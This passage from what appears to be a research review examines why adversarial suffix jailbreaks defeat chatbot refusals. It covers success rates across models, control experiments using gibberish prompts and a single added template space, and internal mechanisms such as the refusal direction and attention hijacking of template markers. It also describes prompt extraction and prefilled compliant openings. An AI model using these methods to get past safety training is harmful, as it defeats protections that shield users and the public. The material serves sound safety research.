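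If suffixes succeed because refusal training is a thin layer added at the end, teaching safety from the start of pretraining should help. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) tried this by rewriting harmful web pages to explain the dangers, adding conversations with refusals, and tagging harmful passages. The resulting base models gave fewer harmful responses than ordinary ones and kept more of their safety after fine-tuning on harmless data.

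In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety material at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. The models that never received it were pretrained only on text that had passed a safety filter. The researchers then gave every model the same instruction and safety tuning and searched for new suffixes on each one.

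With ordinary text generation, the timing made no noticeable difference to how often the suffixes worked, even between a model trained on refusals throughout pretraining and one first trained on them in tuning. This counts somewhat against the thin-layer explanation, but the evidence is modest because the models were small and all of them received the same safety tuning at the end.

Timing did matter with SafeBeam, a method that generates several continuations at once and drops those in which the model predicts that the tag for harmful text is likely to come next. With SafeBeam, models first trained on the safety material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were much more resistant than the others. Sam and colleagues summarise this as showing that a later start makes models more robust to suffixes, but their results support that only for SafeBeam. The protection came from using the model to check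 its own output, and the suffixes may still have affected the underlying predictions just as much.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built a similar check into the training text. About every hundred words, they inserted a short label marking the passage as safe or unsafe, and after an unsafe passage they added the token that ends a document. The model learned to judge what it had just written and to stop if it was harmful. They compared it with an ordinary model and one from the earlier safety-pretraining work. All three had 1.7 billion parameters and complied with very few plain harmful requests. Suffix attacks succeeded least often against the self-checking model on both sets of requests, whether the team counted missing refusals or had another AI model judge the answers.

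Self-checking seems to address the problem that refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens, because a suffix that produces a compliant opening still has to get past the next safety label. But the self-checking model's later tuning also included matching labels, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from pretraining.

Removing harmful text from pretraining can fail to make a model safer. In Sam and colleagues' tests before tuning, the base models trained only on safe text were the least safe. Li and colleagues offer a possible explanation, based on a small set of made-up drugs and their effects. They removed every statement that named a drug as a way to cause a given harm, but kept ordinary statements about side effects. When they supplied the first word of an answer, the tuned model still named a harmful drug in 30.6% of cases, because it could work backwards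 from the side effects. Deleting the side-effect statements as well nearly eliminated harmful answers, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

So a suffix that removes a refusal can lead the model to give an answer that appeared nowhere in its training data. The answer may still be well within what people can work out, since someone who knew the side effects could make the same inference.

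### How vulnerable recent models are

Published success rates vary so much that there is no single figure for how well suffixes work, even on one old model:

| Study | Model attacked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, a new suffix for each request | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56% |
| Zou and colleagues, one suffix on unseen requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 84% |
| Tan and colleagues | Five fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat | 47% on average |
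| *Beyond Suffixes* | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35% to 41% |
| Meade and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 4 points above the natural baseline |

*Beyond Suffixes* (2026) also reports success rates of 10% to 15% for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model. The rate depends on whether the researchers optimised the gibberish to go before or after the request and on where they then placed it. Tan and colleagues report a 44% success rate for fine-tuned versions of the same model. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks can weaken refusals, which may account for some of the difference, but the two studies also used different tests.

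Tan and colleagues' direct attacks on fine-tuned versions of two somewhat newer models succeeded 35% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 59% for Qwen2.5 7B. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* extends GCG to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and finds that the attack works more easily on requests for harmful code than on other harmful requests.

These models are all small by current standards. Searching for a suffix directly requires a model's weights, which developers keep secret for the strongest commercial systems, so outsiders can only try suffixes found on other models. A low success rate in such a test may mean only that the suffix did not transfer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses transferred suffixes but reruns three other attacks against each model, which puts the suffix attack at a disadvantage in that comparison.

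### What makes base and tuned models hard to compare

A base model often complies without any attack, so an attack's raw success rate can be misleading. The Llama 2 base model that Qi and colleagues tested already complied about 70% of the time, so a suffix with a 70% success rate would have achieved almost nothing. Subtracting this baseline, as Meade and colleagues do, is better but still distorts comparisons between models, because a model that starts at 70% can rise by at most 30 points, whereas one that starts near zero can rise by almost 100. Meade and colleagues also count any fall below the baseline as zero, which hides cases where a suffix made a model safer.

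Measuring changes in log-odds avoids the ceiling. A rise from 70% to 90% is a change of 1.35, while a rise from 0.01% to 1%, less than one percentage point, is a change of 4.6.

The conversation format is harder to equalise. A chatbot has learned that a certain marker means its turn to answer, but to many base models the same marker is just an unusual string. Leaving it out for the base model gives the two models different inputs, while keeping it makes the base model's prompt unfamiliar before the attacker adds anything. It would be best to test both models with and without the markers.

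How researchers decide whether an attack succeeded can also favour one kind of model. Carlini and colleagues' word search counted as a success a reply in which Vicuna swore at the user and then said it was joking. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* found much higher success rates when it checked how answers began than when GPT-4o judged them. Checking only for refusals works especially badly for base models, which may neither refuse nor give a useful answer. Llama-Guard, the safety classifier that Meade and colleagues used, can flag a toxic reply even if it has nothing to do with the request.

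Finally, a recent "base" model may have already learned to refuse some requests, either from instruction data, as in Olmo 3, or from chatbot conversations on web pages collected since 2022. A suffix that changes such a model's behavior may therefore be acting on refusal behavior learned in pretraining.

### What a clean experiment would need

A better experiment would start with a base model whose training text contains no chatbot conversations. Researchers would tune one copy to follow instructions and never refuse, and another on the same instructions plus refusals. Comparing the two copies would isolate the effect of refusal training, and comparing the first copy with the base model would show the effect of instruction tuning.

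The researchers would then search for suffixes on all three models and try each suffix on the other two. Every search would use the same targets and run until extra effort stopped helping. They would check the search method on problems with known solutions, as Carlini and colleagues did. For each model, they would measure the probability of the target string with no suffix, with random gibberish and with the optimised suffix. They would also need to read the full answers, because a model that is likely to begin with the target string may not continue with harmful content.

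No published study appears to have done all of this. Melamed, McCabe and Huang attacked both base models and their tuned versions, but they only looked for gibberish that reproduced the effect of ordinary prompts. Meade and colleagues varied the tuning on one base model but didn't attack the base model. Sam and colleagues controlled the pretraining data closely, but every model they attacked with suffixes had also had safety tuning. They showed that training several models of this size from scratch for one safety experiment is affordable, and repeating their experiment with separate models with and without refusal training would need only a little extra tuning.

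## Control experiments on tuned models: harmless targets and unoptimised changes

A suffix attack on a chatbot combines a harmful request with an optimised string, and researchers have tried removing each in separate experiments. One kind of experiment uses optimised gibberish to make the model produce harmless text. There is no refusal to overcome, so any success must come from steering the model's predictions. The other kind keeps the harmful request but adds only a trivial, unoptimised change. Any success then suggests that the refusal was already fragile.

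### Gibberish aimed at harmless sentences

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, tried to make four tuned models recite 800 chosen sentences. (This is James Zou, not the Zou who led the 2023 attack work.) They took 200 sentences each from Wikipedia articles, news headlines, corporate emails and the harmful strings that Zou and colleagues had collected for their exact-string test. For each sentence, an automated search looked for a 20-token user message that would make the model write it. An attempt succeeded if the reply contained the sentence word for word.

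| Source of the sentences | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 40% | 30% | 66% | 71% |
| News headlines | 29% | 13% | 40% | 44% |
| Corporate emails | 20% | 13% | 35% | 35% |
| Harmful strings | 55% | 42% | 81% | 77% |

With optimised prompts, Vicuna-7B produced two-thirds of the Wikipedia sentences, such as a statement that a certain moth belongs to a certain family. Chatbots aren't trained to refuse to write such sentences, so the optimised tokens must have steered the model to them. When the prompt was a string of random tokens, the models typically replied that the question made no sense.

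Short sentences were much easier to obtain than long ones. For targets of up to ten tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates were below 20% and 10% respectively. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate for Wikipedia sentences on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 40% to 67%.

Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, also seemed to matter. Wikipedia sentences and harmful strings had the lowest average perplexity and the highest success rates. The pattern was unclear for individual sentences, but when Cherepanova and Zou used targets made of random tokens, which have extremely high perplexity, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time. A short prompt can therefore make the model produce a particular ordinary sentence, but can rarely make it produce text that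 no person would write.

The prompts often contained clues to the target sentence. On average, about two of the 20 tokens also appeared in the target, although prompts with more shared tokens were not significantly more successful. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often included "wiki", a word that never appeared in the targets. A person might guess from this that the message was about an encyclopedia, but would be very unlikely to reply with the exact sentence the researchers had chosen.

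Removing or replacing a single token made more than 70% of successful prompts fail, and removing the punctuation made 97% fail. A prompt with one token changed is still gibberish and just as unfamiliar to the model, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain why the original worked. However, the test is strict, because it counts a changed prompt as a failure even if it produces nearly the right sentence.

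### Does refusal training reach gibberish at all?

In all four models, the harmful strings had the highest success rate. Cherepanova and Zou infer that alignment may be missing on inputs unlike those in the training data. They reason that if refusal training had any effect on such inputs, harmful strings should be harder to obtain than harmless ones.

Another of their measurements supports this inference. They asked each model in plain English to repeat each sentence and calculated how probable the sentence was as a reply. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average loss per token was 1.9 nats for Wikipedia sentences and 2.5 for harmful strings, so the harmful text was less probable. With the gibberish prompts, the order reversed, with a loss of 0.60 for Wikipedia sentences and 0.48 for harmful strings. The other three models showed the same reversal. Whatever made the harmful strings less probable after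 a plain request seemed not to have that effect after gibberish.

But the sources also differ in the length and perplexity of their sentences. Cherepanova and Zou found both to be important, yet they did not match the harmful strings with harmless sentences of similar length and perplexity. Emails were the hardest or joint hardest to obtain from every model, and that can't be because the models had learned to refuse them. The result also depends somewhat on the scoring. When the researchers accepted replies very close in meaning to the target, Vicuna-13B produced 84% of the Wikipedia sentences and 80% of the harmful strings.

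The inference also needs a comparison with base models, which the study did not include. Suppose the same search would have obtained 75% of the harmful strings and 40% of the Wikipedia sentences from the Llama 2 base model. The tuned model's 55% and 40% would then show that refusal training gave some protection against gibberish prompts, but not enough. If the base model's rates were also 55% and 40%, refusal training would seem to have given none. The published figures are compatible with either case.

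Cherepanova and Zou tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. They searched for gibberish prompts that would make it write 60 sentences about the books, and succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 66% for the original model. Training a model to forget is different from training it to refuse, but the result shows that tuning can affect a model's replies to gibberish.

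There was also little for the models to refuse, because these prompts, unlike those in a suffix attack, contained no readable request.

### Other targets without a harmful request

*Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of goals, mostly on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the simplest, called the numbers test, the model had to reply with a particular 15-digit number. The probability of this reply was effectively zero without the attack, but with 256 optimised tokens the model produced the number every time.

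They consider the objection that this works only because a string of digits is harmless and unlike anything in the model's training. They reply that the same method also produces profanity and false statements, which tuning is supposed to prevent. But the number's harmlessness helps in working out what a suffix exploits, because it rules out a disabled refusal as the explanation. The prompt's length is a bigger problem, because it was many times longer than the number and so had plenty of room for hints about the digits. Cherepanova and Zou's low success rate with random strings and only 20 tokens suggests that this extra room matters.

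An optimised prompt made Llama-2-7B-Chat begin its reply with an obscenity every time. In the example that Geiping and colleagues give, the model then apologised and refused to comply, so the attack had controlled the opening words without switching off the refusal. They suggest that in some such cases the model treats the obscenity as something the user wrote, because the prompt leaves a bracket open and the reply closes it.

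Other attacks made a model go against the instructions its operator had placed at the start of the conversation. A single optimised string could make it reveal those instructions, even when they were new to it and told it to keep them secret. The string worked about as well with only symbols and punctuation as with words. Against a fake customer-service bot for a car dealer, however, optimised prompts that could include garbled words produced a promise of a forbidden refund almost every time, while prompts limited to symbols succeeded about 10% of the time. The successful prompts contained recognisable pieces of the promise, so a human employee could have understood some of what the customer wanted, but probably would not have granted it.

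Geiping and colleagues also searched for a prompt that would make the model repeat a greeting 24 times. The average reply grew from 128 tokens to 6,019, because the model continued with a long run of gibberish after the repetitions. Hardly anyone would answer a message this way, so the reply is more clearly outside the range of human writing than a recited sentence is, though it shows the model breaking down rather than an ability that people lack.

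Many of the attack strings that Geiping and colleagues found resemble fragments of computer code, and the replies often continue the code. They think this will be hard to prevent, because developers want models to learn from both code and ordinary language. A model that continues code with more code is doing what it was trained to do, even if a person would not reply that way. When the researchers excluded code-like tokens, they could still extract hidden instructions, but less often. These experiments also used only chat models.

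### One stray space

A much smaller change, a single added space, can make some chatbots stop refusing harmful requests. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025, *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*) discovered this when a mistake in another experiment added a space to the end of Vicuna's chat template. The template is the fixed text around the user's message, and it ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The researchers then gave a range of models 100 harmful requests, with and without the extra space.

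| Model | Harmful answers, normal template | Harmful answers, one extra space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 0% |

Lin and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. This method can miss refusals that are worded unusually. When Geiping and colleagues optimised a string to suppress such phrases, Llama 2 sometimes declined in mock-Shakespearean English. But Lin and colleagues checked 80 outputs by hand and found that the method had classified 74 correctly, an error rate too low to explain a rise from 3% to 100%.

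In the preprint of the same study, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) also tried putting the space just before or just after the user's own words. Vicuna-7B's rate stayed at 3%, so a user cannot cause the problem just by typing a space. At the end of the template, the space is in effect the first character of the answer, whereas a suffix comes before the assistant's turn begins. Adding a space to the end of the template is therefore closer to writing the start of the answer for the model than to a suffix attack.

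### Why a space matters

Lin and colleagues trace the effect to how models divide text into tokens. In English, a space usually forms part of the token for the word that follows it, so a space on its own is a rare token. In 10,000 samples of web text, they found that at least 96% of these separate spaces came before a number with most of the models' vocabularies. A model that sees one is therefore likely to predict a number, and a number at the start of a reply often begins a numbered list. After writing "1.", the model tends to continue with the steps the user asked for.

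The first tokens of the answers fit this account for some models. None of the models began with a number without the space, but with it Vicuna-7B did so 82% of the time, and Guanaco-7B and Mistral-7B almost always did. Starting the answers of two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a space did not make them more harmful. Starting them with the digit that opens a numbered list raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 28% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 19% to 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

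The explanation doesn't cover every model. ChatGLM-6B began most of its answers with ordinary letters even after the space, although its rate of harmful answers rose by 54 points. The effect also varied a lot between characters. On Vicuna-7B, two spaces raised the rate to only 21%, and a colon to 7%. An unfamiliar character is not enough to make Vicuna comply, and much depends on what the character makes the model likely to write next.

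That makes the space an imperfect control. Nobody searched for it or chose it to produce a particular answer, but it still changes the model's predictions through an association learned in pretraining. The refusal fails because a small, accidental change in those predictions is enough to override it.

Tuning can also make the model more robust. Lin and colleagues trained two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 examples, adding a space token before each example for only one copy. When the template included the extra space, the copy trained with it gave harmful answers 23% of the time, compared with 99% for the other copy. Llama 2 may be resistant for a similar reason, because it already begins every answer with a space. The training did not solve the general problem, since other punctuation still worked against the more robust copy.

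*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) examines models that became less safe when trained to copy another model's answers. Removing parts of the prompt template changed how much safety they lost, but no single token explained the loss in all the model families tested.

### Mismatched generalisation

An extra space is a good example of the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues describe, in which pretraining covers an input but safety training does not. With the extra space, Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 38.7% to 36.3%, while its rate of harmful answers nearly tripled.

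Wei and colleagues found that greater ability can make the problem worse. When they encoded harmful requests in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the encoding. They conclude that making models larger will not solve the problem by itself, and that safety measures need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* extends the idea to combined attacks, on the hypothesis that techniques a model can resist separately may work together because the combination is further from its safety training.

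Their other explanation for jailbreaks is "competing objectives", in which a prompt makes a model's training to follow instructions and continue text naturally conflict with its training to refuse. For example, GPT-4 gave harmful answers 22% of the time when told to begin with an agreeable phrase, compared with 6% when told to begin with "Hello!". A stray space seems to combine both problems, because refusal training did not cover it and it encourages an opening that people rarely follow with a refusal.

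Optimised gibberish fits the definition of mismatched generalisation less well. Separate spaces, numbered lists and Base64 all appear in web text, so the model learns something about how to continue them during pretraining. A particular string of 20 optimised tokens almost certainly never appeared there, so it is outside the pretraining distribution too. Mismatched generalisation still applies if the model answers the plain request and ignores the string. But if the string makes the model recite an unrelated sentence, pretraining has also generalised strangely, and better coverage in refusal training would address only part of the problem.

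### A base model among the chatbots

In the published version of the study, adding the extra space raised the original LLaMA-7B's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 92%. The preprint says the experiments tested chat models, but its list of downloads links the name LLaMA-7B to the version trained only to predict text. If the link is right, the extra space changed the behaviour of a model that had never had refusal training.

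The 1% figure is surprising because base models often comply with harmful requests. *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, a forum post, reports that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, and *SafeEvo* (2026) gives a range of 15% to 48% for pretrained-only models. In a comment on the forum post, a researcher reports that the base model Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests with a bare template and 100% when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant. Many of these refusals were "incompetent", meaning that the model claimed not to understand or not to know how. If LLaMA-7B's template contained a similar description, that might explain its refusals too.

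A base model can therefore learn some refusals from ordinary text, and one character may be enough to disrupt those as well. That would be evidence that the fragility doesn't come entirely from the tuning stage. But the evidence is thin, because some of the 92% could be rambling or nonsense. The same list also links the name Llama 3 to a base release, and that model's rate rose only from 0% to 3%.

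### What the controls leave open

Optimised suffixes can steer tuned models even when the target output is harmless and there is nothing to refuse. Refusals can also fail after changes that were not optimised to steer the model. Tuned models therefore have both weaknesses, and a particular suffix attack could rely on either or both. The balance may differ between models.

On Vicuna-7B, the universal suffix from 2023 succeeded on 98% of unseen requests. A single space in the right place did just as well, so the suffix's high success rate is not evidence that it had to steer the model precisely. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the space had no effect, while the universal suffix worked 84% of the time. The suffix must have done more there than make the input slightly unusual.

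The search may have steered Llama 2 towards the opening words of a compliant answer. Cherepanova and Zou's prompts were powerful enough to do this, since they could often make the same model write a ten-token sentence without an accompanying request. Or the search may have found one of the few inputs on which Llama 2's refusals fail. Such inputs seem to exist, since several single characters from non-Latin scripts raised the smaller Llama 2 chat model's rate to between 10% and 37% in the preprint, although some of those answers may have been nonsense or refusals in another language.

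Researchers cannot combine the two controls to estimate how much each weakness contributes, because neither experiment measures the refusal factor in an actual suffix attack. A suffix follows a readable request and comes before the assistant's marker, but Cherepanova and Zou replaced the request with gibberish, and Lin and colleagues put the space after the marker.

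## What changes inside the model

Neither control experiment shows what happens inside a model when a suffix overcomes a refusal, so several groups have recorded chatbots' internal numbers during an attack. Most of this work builds on the discovery that one pattern in those numbers largely controls whether a chatbot refuses.

### The refusal direction

A language model processing a prompt keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations, and each layer of the network updates the list. A list of 2,000 numbers can be treated as a point in a 2,000-dimensional space, so changing the activations moves the point in some direction.

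To find the refusal direction, researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They record the activations at the last token of each prompt, average them within each set, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}$$

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two tests from 2024 that showed the direction's role in refusal. Removing the direction from a tuned model's activations made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The original experiments found such a direction in 13 open chat models.

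The name "refusal direction" is slightly misleading, because harmful requests differ from harmless ones in their content as well as in how a chatbot responds. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found a second direction for harmfulness. Moving the activations along it made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while moving them along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing how harmful the model judged the request to be.

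According to the same work, some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. The model still represents the request as harmful but answers it anyway, as the refusal reading predicts. This finding may not apply to suffixes, because it covers only some kinds of jailbreak.

Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons or for lack of an ability. The directions differed, but moving the activations along any of them had much the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Removing a direction left other components of refusal in place.

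### How suffixes move the activations

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) measured how suffixes affect the refusal direction in four tuned models. For each model, they took 100 harmful requests and searched for 100 suffixes per request. They then tried each of the 10,000 suffixes on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 combinations per model. Another AI model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human raters 98.65% of the time in a check.

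They wanted to know which measurements predict that a suffix will work on a new request. Write $a$ for the activations after the bare request and $a'$ for the activations after the request plus the suffix. The three main predictors are:

- **Refusal connectivity**, $a \cdot v$, which measures how strongly the bare request activates the refusal direction.
- **Suffix push**, $a \cdot v - a' \cdot v$, which measures how far the suffix moves the activations against that direction.
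- **Orthogonal shift**, the length of the part of $a' - a$ at right angles to $v$, which measures how far the suffix moves the activations in all other directions combined.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, and the refusal direction has length 1 and points along the first axis. If the bare request gives $a = (4, 1)$ and the suffix changes this to $a' = (1, 5)$, the refusal connectivity is 4, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

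The table converts Ball and colleagues' results into the factor by which the odds of success change when a predictor rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. A factor below 1 means success becomes less likely. The analysis accounts for all three predictors in every column except the last.

| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Orthogonal shift, considered alone |
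|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.28 | 21 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Vicuna, 13B | 0.008 | 32 | 0.46 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B | 0.25 | 37 | 0.76 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.84 (not significant) | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

Suffixes that push the model strongly away from refusal are much more likely to work, and in most of the models, suffixes work best on requests that only weakly activate refusal without one. Whether a suffix works on a new request hardly depends on how similar that request is in meaning to the original. These results are good evidence that successful suffixes weaken refusal.

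If suffixes affected only refusal, the orthogonal shift, which is movement in other directions, shouldn't help them succeed. Taken alone, the shift predicts success in all four models, which seems to be evidence that suffixes do more than affect refusal. But its effect shrinks once the analysis includes the push against refusal, and reverses for Vicuna and Llama 2. This is probably because suffixes that push hard against refusal also tend to move the activations far in other directions. Ball and colleagues call the shift's role secondary and dependent on the model.

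Even a large, consistent effect would not show that suffixes disturb the underlying predictor. The orthogonal shift measures how far the activations move but not where they go, and some of the movement could be along other refusal directions. Some of it comes from reading 20 more tokens.

A weak effect doesn't rule out steering either, because a small movement in the right direction might make "Sure" much more likely while adding little to the total distance.

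### From the suffix to the start of the answer

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) traced how a suffix's influence reaches the answer. They mainly studied a tuned Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, using 1,200 suffixes and 741 harmful requests. Information passes between tokens only through attention, so they could block the flow from the suffix to one part of the sequence at a time and see whether the attack still worked.

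The attacks depended most on the short run of template markers between the user's message and the answer. Blocking the flow of information from the suffix to those markers made nearly every previously successful attack fail, while blocking the flow to other parts of the sequence made attacks fail only occasionally.

This result is not very surprising, because the model chooses the first word of its answer from the activations at the last marker. Anything that changes that word has to change those activations, even in a base model with no refusals. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a compliant opening already supplied. Blocking the flow to the markers still made most of the attacks fail. With the opening supplied, many suffixes also made harmful answers more likely than a row of exclamation marks did. The suffix must therefore do more than produce the opening words, which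 fits Kolter's remark that inserting a compliant sentence is less effective than getting the model to generate one.

They also tested the reverse on 300 pairs of attacks, each pair containing one failed and one successful attack on the same request. They copied what attention had delivered to the markers in the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then worked, even though their suffixes were unchanged. Copying the same information for the first few answer tokens helped only slightly more.

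To measure how much the suffix contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues used what they call a dominance score. At each layer, attention adds a vector $Y$ to the last marker's activations, and $Y$ is the sum of a contribution $Y_i$ from each token. The score of a group of tokens $T$ is

$$D_T = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in T} Y_i\right) \cdot Y}{\|Y\|^2}$$

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1, so if the suffix's tokens have a combined score of 0.8, the suffix supplies 80% of what attention adds in the direction of the total.

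Successful suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other added text that Ben-Tov and colleagues tried, including random characters, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. In a request about bomb-making, the request's contribution faded from the early layers onward, and the suffix supplied nearly all of the attention output in some later layers. The researchers call this hijacking. The answer's tokens can still attend directly to the request, which would explain why the answer still suits it.

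Suffixes with higher dominance scores also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 at one of the layers where it was strongest. The relationship held even among attempts the model refused, so high dominance is not just a by-product of a successful attack.

The researchers then weakened the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the markers, cutting each to a tenth of its strength. Attack prompts that had worked about 60% of the time then worked 9% of the time on Gemma 2, 16% on a Qwen 2.5 model and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about two percentage points. The mechanism therefore matters in three model families, although most of the detailed evidence comes from one small model.

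*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests why the markers are such a good target. It found that a tuned model's assessment of whether a conversation is harmful is concentrated in the markers that open the assistant's turn. When researchers inserted those markers partway through a harmful answer, they could detect the harm much more clearly from the markers' activations than from those of the answer's own tokens. A suffix that floods the markers with its own information therefore interferes where the model normally decides whether to refuse.

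### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

This mechanism fits the evidence that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". If the model's safety depends mostly on that opening, an attack has to change only what happens just before it.

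They say training stops there partly because reinforcement learning scores a model on its own answers. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening that training could penalise.

An experiment on undoing safety training gives causal support for this account. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they added a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to the original model's, mainly for the first five tokens of each answer, the same examples raised the rate to only 4.6%.

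They also tried to make refusal training affect later parts of the answer. They wrote examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, and trained the same chat model on these and ordinary harmless requests. They then tried three attacks on the original and retrained models: supplying the start of a harmful answer, searching for suffixes, and sampling answers while varying how randomly the model picks each token.

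| Attack | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42% to 57% | 3% to 5% |
| Suffix search, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Suffix search, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first set of requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, third set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Suffixes still worked nearly a fifth of the time on a model that nearly always recovers from a compliant opening, which suggests that they do more than produce such an opening. This agrees with Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that suffixes keep helping after the opening is in place. However, the new training examples closely resembled the first attack and included no optimised gibberish, so the training may have generalised less well to suffixes.

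Later methods suppress unsafe text further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* introduces safety examples in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, its method suppressed the unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

### What measurements on tuned models leave out

All seven models in the two studies of suffix mechanisms had been tuned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The measurements show that suffixes suppress refusal in such models, but they don't show whether they also change the output of the underlying pretrained model.

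A drop in the refusal signal is not enough to show how a suffix works. A model's activations just before it answers determine its first word. If a suffix made "Sure" almost certain without acting directly on the refusal signal, the activations would probably still look less like those that precede "I cannot", and the signal would fall. A weaker signal could therefore be a result of steering the model toward "Sure" as well as a cause of compliance.

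Attention hijacking also fits either explanation. A suffix that dominates the last few tokens could prevent a refusal by drawing attention away from the request, or it could push the model directly toward the target string. Running the same suffixes through the base version of each model would help distinguish these effects, but neither study did this. Even that comparison would be complicated, because some base models already refuse.

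### Refusal before refusal training

*Base LLMs Refuse Too*, the forum post that reported an average refusal rate of 48% in three base models, also looked for refusal directions in them. The models were Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and the first LLaMA (7 billion). Their chat versions refused 90% of the same harmful requests on average. Both base and chat versions refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to the content of the requests rather than refusing at random.

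The researchers computed one refusal direction from each base model and another from its chat version. Adding either direction to the base model's activations made it refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, but it also began to refuse harmless ones. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals. The researchers conclude that chat training in these two models mostly strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already produced.

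LLaMA was different. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, often in short, blunt statements. Adding a refusal direction still produced more refusals, but these were often statements that the model didn't understand or couldn't do the task. Removing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing, but its chat version, Vicuna, did stop when the direction found in Vicuna was removed. Tuning may therefore have given Vicuna a new refusal mechanism. This matters for the 2023 attack because its inventors used Vicuna to find many of their suffixes.

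Commenters objected that Qwen and Gemma may not be pure predictors of human text. Qwen 1.5 may have been trained partly on synthetic text and instruction data, as the next generation of Qwen was. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Both models also came out after ChatGPT, so their web data could include its refusals. The first LLaMA's web data predates ChatGPT, so its refusals probably didn't come from chatbot transcripts. But its outputs were often poor, and some of its refusals may have been due more to poor text generation than to a tendency to refuse.

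Olmo 3 makes the question easier to study because its training data is public. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that the 7-billion-parameter base model refused 56.3% of unsafe requests and 5.5% of safe ones that used similar language. They also found paragraphs in its training data that open with phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". Some of this base model's refusals could therefore be imitations of chatbots.

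Those refusals depend heavily on how the answer begins:

| Start of the base model's answer | Refusals of unsafe requests | Harmful answers to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing supplied | 56.3% | 27.3% |
| "Okay" after a space | 38.2% | 42.5% |
| "Okay" after a full stop and a blank line | 81.9% | 0.2% |
| "Sure," | 17.7% | 56.5% |

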